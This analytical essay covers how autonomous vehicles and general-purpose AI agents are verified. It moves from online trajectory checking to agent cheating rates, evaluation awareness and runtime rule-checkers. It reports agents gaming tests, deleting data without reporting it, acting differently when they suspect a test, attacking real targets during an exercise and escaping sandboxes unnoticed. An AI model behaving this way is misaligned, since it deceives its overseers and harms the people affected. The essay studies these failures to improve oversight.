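Waymo's broader argument for carrying its record forward is that good results on the road are evidence that its approval process works, and so a reason to trust what the process approves next, including expansion into new areas. This is a better argument than adding up miles from different software. But if Waymo is validating the process, each approval is a trial, and there have been far fewer approvals than miles. The process approved freeway driving before the spring incidents and again after the June update, and cars entered closed lanes after both approvals.

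### Checking each trajectory in 50 milliseconds

A car can still check that every trajectory will leave it a safe way to stop. Pek and colleagues (2020) present a method for this in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*. Their checker sits between the planner and the car's controls and can work with many kinds of planner. Pek, Koschi and Althoff explain in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that the checking is done on the road because traffic varies too much for anyone to verify every situation in advance, even after grouping similar ones.

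*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains how such a check works. The car starts in a safe state, with an approved emergency manoeuvre ready. The planner proposes a trajectory, and the checker accepts it only if another safe emergency manoeuvre will be available at the next planning step. If not, the planner adjusts the trajectory and tries again. If it finds nothing acceptable, the car carries out the manoeuvre approved in the previous step. The car therefore always has a safe emergency manoeuvre available.

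Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), one behind the other. The car in front could brake at 8 m/s² and stop within 25 metres. The rear car's emergency manoeuvre uses gentler braking of 4 m/s², the compromise chosen in the 2018 paper, and takes 50 metres. The rear car therefore needs a gap of at least 26 metres, which covers the 25-metre difference in stopping distance and the one metre it travels before the next trajectory. If the planner proposes closing the gap to 20 metres, the checker rejects the proposal without needing to estimate how likely the car in front is to brake.

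Harder emergency braking would allow a smaller gap but would be rougher on passengers. It would also reduce how far ahead the checker has to predict, from five seconds to two and a half. The checker calculates everywhere other road users could go in that time, and that area grows quickly. If a car can accelerate at 4 m/s², the uncertainty about its position grows to 50 metres after five seconds, but only 12.5 metres after two and a half. When the checker predicts too far ahead, these areas can fill the road, causing it to reject reasonable driving.

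Pek and colleagues keep the regions manageable by assuming that other road users obey the traffic rules. Without this assumption, they would have to allow for any oncoming car swerving across the centre line, and hardly any trajectory on a two-way road would pass. They call the resulting guarantee legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the rules. It doesn't cover a collision with a driver who runs a red light. The guarantee also depends on the sensors being accurate to within known limits and on the brakes performing as expected.

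The check also has to be quick. At 20 trajectories a second, the car has 50 milliseconds to write and check each one, and Pek and a co-author note that earlier methods were too slow for planners working at that rate. Each nearby road user adds to the calculation, so the check takes longer in heavier traffic. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff describe a checker that starts with a rough overestimate of where other road users could go and refines it if time allows. If time runs out, the checker may reject a good trajectory, but the overestimate shouldn't make it accept a bad one.

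The checker can stay the same when the planner changes, an advantage it shares with the X-62A's safety system. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* proposes using its monitor to approve AI components and frequently changed software, though the version it tested had limited ability to handle moving traffic. *SanDRA* (2025) applies a similar check to a language model's driving decisions. It also removes options that would break certain traffic rules, such as keeping a safe distance.

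A check for a safe way to stop might not have kept Waymo's cars out of the closed lanes. An empty lane behind a row of cones leaves plenty of room to brake, so a trajectory into it could easily pass. Adding a rule against closed lanes would help only when the closure appears in the checker's data. If the checker uses the same perception software as the planner, it will also miss any construction zone that the planner misses. Assumptions about other road users may also fail in a closed lane, because a worker can step into it or reverse a truck along it without breaking any rule.

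## General-purpose AI agents: testing the model instead of the plan

When Waymo's cars had trouble on freeways, the company could keep them off those roads. It is much harder to limit a general-purpose AI agent this way. Such an agent is an AI model that does jobs on a computer by running commands, editing files and using websites, and its user may ask it to repair a program and then book a conference venue. The model is the planner, and its tools are the executor. The model usually chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, so there is often no finished plan to check before work starts.

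Developers and outside testers therefore test the model. They give it many tasks, count how often it misbehaves and publish the rate. It is hard to know how well that rate predicts the model's behavior on a task that wasn't in the test.

### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker compares 20 models by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating, or reward hacking, includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

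The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
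| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom models is much too large to be chance, but models with similar scores are hard to rank. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Two models from the same company can differ greatly, so one model's score doesn't apply to its replacement.

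Each score is also an average, so a model that scores 0.8% could cheat in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps users spot such a weakness, but only for tasks that resemble something in the test.

Repeating the scenarios doesn't solve this. Running each scenario five times shows how consistently a model behaves in that scenario, but little about how it would behave in a 26th. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of everything users ask for, and a model never cheated in any run, it could still be prone to cheat on up to 11% of users' tasks. More repeats would barely lower that limit.

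The scenarios aren't a random sample either. Gray Swan's researchers wrote them, presumably so that each one offers a chance to cheat. Many real tasks offer no such chance, so the rate in everyday use may be well below the score. But a real task may also contain a temptation missing from all 25 scenarios. Nobody has an operational profile for "anything a user might type", so there is no obvious way to correct for the difference.

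Other tests show how much the cheating rate depends on the set-up. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs with the ordinary prompt and 8.5% with the strictest one, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. Four models cheated more often under a prompt against cheating. Under the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating, whereas an earlier audit with a different method had put that share at 3.4%. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks.

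Some of the variation comes from how testers detect cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has an AI model read each run and flag violations, and it treats the resulting rates as lower limits because that model can miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in the tasks, so that software can detect whether an agent used one. This should make the count more reliable, but it covers only the planted shortcuts.

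Longer jobs increase the risk of cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) links tasks into chains to imitate longer work. If a week's job for an agent amounted to 20 of Gray Swan's scenarios, each with an independent 0.8% risk of cheating, the chance of cheating at least once would be about 15%.

### When a model recognises the test

Test engineers normally assume that a controller behaves the same way on the test bench as it does in use. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of deliberately violating that assumption. Software in some of its diesel cars recognised the official emissions test from the steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. On a test bench, for example, the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them in ordinary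 driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road with portable equipment. Repeating the official test would never have exposed it, because even a thousand passes would have shown only that failures were rare in a mode that drivers hardly ever used.

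Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect a test, but an AI model may notice that a situation looks artificial without being programmed to do so. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

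This shows that nearly all of the evidence from that test comes from runs in which the model had considered that it might be in a test. It doesn't show that the model was sure, that the thought changed what it did, or that the model can tell tests from real work. Volkswagen's software could tell a test from real driving because the steering wheel moves on the road. If Mythos 5.2 has the same suspicion in 96% of its real tasks, the suspicion doesn't help it tell the two apart.

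The effect on a test result depends on how differently the model behaves when it is suspicious. Let s be the share of runs in which it suspects a test, a its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and b its rate in the others. The overall rate is then

s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose a is 1% and b is 10%. With s at 96%, as in the AISI test, testers would measure a rate of about 1.4%. If the model were suspicious in only 20% of real tasks, its rate there would be 8.2%, about six times as high. If a and b were equal, suspicion would not affect the rate.

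Estimating b from the same test is hard. In 1,000 runs, only about 40 would be free of suspicion, and even if the model behaved well in all 40, b could be as high as 7%. Those 40 runs may also involve unusual tasks.

A second measurement comes closer to the effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a study in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the audited runs of Mythos 5.2, an AI judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. That objection seems right, because nobody can correct the test results for the effect without knowing its direction and size.

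Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. MIRI reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. A model can also mistake real life for a test, which may be more dangerous. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left its internet connection on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

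Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because the models were better trained or because they recognised the test.

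Measuring in ordinary use was the remedy that worked for Volkswagen. For agents, this would mean having people review a random sample of finished real tasks, much as hospitals measure some radiation plans after treatment. Relying on models to reveal their suspicions is becoming riskier, because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The previous best was about six minutes.

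### Rehearsing software on a disposable copy

When an agent works on software, its user can rely less on the model's record because the work itself is easy to test. For example, if an agent writes a script to merge duplicate entries in a customer database, the company can run the script on a copy of the database and count the customers before and after. If the script deletes half of them, the original is unaffected. This test is closer to real conditions than the simulations Perseverance's drivers use, because the copy contains the same data as the original, while the drivers have to simulate sand they have never touched.

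A program that many people will use can go through further stages. Developers run it against their existing tests, then release it to a small share of users and watch for failures before releasing it to everyone. If 1% of users together run the program 100,000 times a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs will appear about ten times on the first day, and the developers can restore the old version. A fault that occurs once in ten million runs would take about 100 days to appear.

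These stages are worth the effort because the program, like an engine control unit's software, will run many times. The merging script will run on the real database only once, but it still gets a thorough test because copying the database is easy.

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The move covered about 535,000 lines of code. Somebody reading 500 lines an hour would need 1,070 hours to review that much, or more than six months of full-time work, so most of the evidence that such a rewrite works has to come from automatic checks such as tests.

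A rewrite is unusually well suited to machine testing because the old version defines the right answer. Developers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, as Dingler and Boenke did with their two simulated processors. Bun's own tests are mostly JavaScript and TypeScript programs that Bun runs, so they apply whichever language Bun itself uses. The Rust compiler also applies fixed rules to reject many kinds of memory error before the program can run. It doesn't fully check code that programmers mark as "unsafe", which a program like Bun needs to work with components in other languages.

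Even a perfect score on all of these would leave gaps. Users may depend on behaviour that nobody wrote a test for. A fault may appear only after days of continuous use, or after an unlucky order of events like the one that stopped the Remote Agent. Comparing the two versions also can't reveal a mistake carried over from the old version to the new.

The agent may also interfere with the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems on which they could cheat by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. Extra tests hidden from the agents improved detection only slightly, while an AI judge detected clear cases very well. A developer can prevent the simplest kind of tampering by keeping the original tests where the agent can't change them.

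A copy protects other people only if the agent can't get out of it. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AISI has also asked models to break out of simulated enclosures while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest enclosure, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, as 凤凰网 reports. When it tried, it got out without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 therefore escaped without setting off an alarm in about 16% of all runs. AISI had switched off the model's usual safeguards, so the rate for the public version may be lower.

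### Actions that no copy can rehearse

A safe copy has to be cut off from the outside world, or the rehearsal will send real emails and charge real cards. So the copy can't show what happens when an action reaches a person or another organisation.

| Action | What a test on a copy can check | What only the real action reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Email to 10,000 customers | Addresses, wording, links | How people understand it and what they do next |
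| Payment to a supplier | Amount, format, accidental duplicates | Whether the money reaches the right company |
| Booking in a hotel's system | Dates and the form of the request | How the hotel's software and staff respond |

Checking the plan before execution can still remove some errors. In *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one AI model wrote a plan and another checked that each tool existed, had the right inputs and was ready to use at that point. On 200 tasks with GPT-5.4, 94% of runs with checked plans contained no invalid action, compared with 47% of runs with unchecked plans. Yet agents with unchecked plans still reached the right final result 94% of the time, because they recovered from their mistakes. Those mistakes did no harm on a disposable copy, but with a real supplier, an early mistake may matter even if the agent later corrects it. The check also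 tests only whether an action is possible, so it would usually miss a payment to the wrong supplier.

Asking a person to confirm an action is the most direct substitute for a rehearsal. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists human approval, human takeover and rollback among the standard safeguards for agents. The person should see the actual message and list of recipients, because the agent's summary would repeat any misunderstanding. Requests should also be few enough that the person can take each one seriously. The staff in Heidelberg had to judge a long series of false alarms about radiation plans, and someone who approves 200 harmless actions a day will probably not read the next one closely.

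Small first steps work when an action can be divided. A company can send an email to ten customers before sending the other 9,990. If all ten react normally, the share who would react badly could still be as high as 26%, so this test is suited to finding faults that affect nearly everyone, such as a broken link. A small first payment can show that the account belongs to the right supplier, but not that the larger amount is correct. Some actions, such as signing a contract, can't be divided.

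Undoing an action depends on somebody noticing in time. A backup would have restored the file in Gray Swan's storage example, but the agent didn't report the deletion. An email program's "unsend" option usually works by holding the message for a few seconds, after which the sender can't retract it. A refund doesn't make up for the weeks a small supplier spent without the money.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 public complaints about agents, gives a rough idea of how often the harm agents cause can't be undone. An AI model sorted the complaints by severity. About 79% involved no real damage or a loss that users could recover from, 17% were costly to fix, and 3.4% caused irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than a nuisance, so the true share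 of irreversible cases may be lower.

### Narrowing the job, and checking each action

Two proposals from 2026 aim to give agents some of the structure that makes a controller testable. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for agents that help to run clinical trials. A team first writes down the agent's purpose, the data it may use, the decisions it may influence and the actions it must not take. The team can then choose representative tests for one job, rather than for anything a user might type.

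The team then calculates a risk score:

risk = autonomy × reversibility × transparency × effect on patients.

Autonomy runs from 1, for an agent that only looks things up, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The other factors start at 1 and rise if the agent's actions are hard to undo, its reasoning is hard to follow or patients could suffer. For example, an agent that plans and carries out a study of existing patient data scores 8 for autonomy, 1 for reversibility, 1 for transparency and 1.25 for its indirect effect on patients. Multiplied together, these give 10, the bottom of the "high" category. A higher score requires more testing and closer monitoring.

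The formula gives little weight to reversibility. An agent that automatically sends follow-up messages to hospitals scores 7 for autonomy. If its messages are hard to take back but its work is transparent and can't affect patients, the total is 7 × 1.5 = 10.5. That is close to the score for the data study, which can't change anything outside its own reports. Burugupalli and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and expect organisations to adjust them. A sensible adjustment would be to require confirmation for every action that can't be undone, whatever the agent's total.

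VITAL also tests the whole run, not just the final answer. An agent that ranks hospitals for a trial might read the trial's requirements correctly and find the right enrolment records, but fail to pass along the fact that one hospital is now full. The ranking would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only the result. Burugupalli and colleagues based the method on 113 documents and interviews with 18 experts, and applied it to four example uses. They have not yet shown that it catches more failures than ordinary testing.

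The other proposal checks each action just before it takes effect. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-checker built for agents that organise medical evacuations and military supplies. The checker applies each proposed action to a shadow copy of its model of the world and lets the action through only if the result breaks no rules.

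The checker keeps a record of earlier actions because some violations arise only from a combination of actions. An agent might mark a flight as medical, plan a route across the front line, add ammunition to the cargo notes and then send the aircraft across. Each step can be lawful alone, but a medical aircraft carrying ammunition loses its legal protection. A simpler checker that looked at one action at a time missed two-thirds of a set of nine such attacks and blocked a third of the legitimate missions. The full checker stopped all nine attacks and blocked no legitimate missions.

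Kekatos and colleagues then ran 400 simulated evacuations with a scripted planner that wasn't given the rules. Without the checker, the planner broke the rules in 77% of missions but always delivered the patient's record. Adding the checker cut violations to zero and deliveries to 85%. In the other 15% of missions, the planner couldn't reach any permitted hospital, so not delivering the record was the correct outcome.

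The same rules worked without changes when a small AI model replaced the script. This is valuable because every simulated mission also tests the checker that would guard live ones. Randomly generated missions exposed a fault that the hand-written tests had missed, which made the checker refuse all 33 legitimate requests of one kind. But only the planner was live in these trials, and the world around it was simulated. In real use, the shadow copy would have to keep up with changes that other organisations make to their own systems. It also could not predict how a doctor would react to reading a patient's record, although it could predict where the record would go.

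The most relevant result for general-purpose agents comes from the team's attempts to get around its own checker. Three tools could put a record in a forbidden place without triggering the location check, and the agent could grant itself permissions meant to come from a commander. Kekatos and colleagues fixed both problems. They conclude that good rules aren't enough unless every tool that can produce an effect goes through the checker. Checking every tool is feasible for an agent with only a few, but an agent with a web browser and a command line can produce the same effect in more ways than anyone could list. Limiting that agent's access is probably a better defence than writing more rules.

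### Whether a good record is enough

A model that cheats in 0.8% of test runs may not need all this supervision. Checking takes time, and a person looking for one bad plan among 125 may well miss it. Passengers already trust driverless cars whose trajectories nobody reviews. For actions that nobody can rehearse, the model's record may also be the best evidence available.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake as well as its probability. Suppose a check costs $1 in staff time and catches every error. If an error costs $50 and happens in 0.8% of tasks, the expected loss is 40 cents, so skipping the check saves money. If the true error rate is ten times the measured one, the expected loss is $4 and the check is worthwhile. For an error that costs $10,000, the check is worthwhile even if the true rate is only a tenth of the measured one. Uncertainty about the model's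 error rate therefore matters most when a mistake would be moderately expensive, because the user can usually skip the check when a mistake would be cheap and should check anyway when it would be very expensive.

A good record is also weaker evidence than a bad one. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view in that title, and some research supports it. Faisal reports that Anthropic found models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. So a score of 62.8% is a good reason not to give a model access to a bank account, but a score of 0.8% doesn't justify granting that access, because a model might behave well when little is at stake, or when it suspects a test, and differently when it can move real money.

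The argument for relying on the model's record alone is weakest for software, since running a script on a copy may cost a few cents. It is strongest for a task like drafting a document, which the user will check by reading it anyway.
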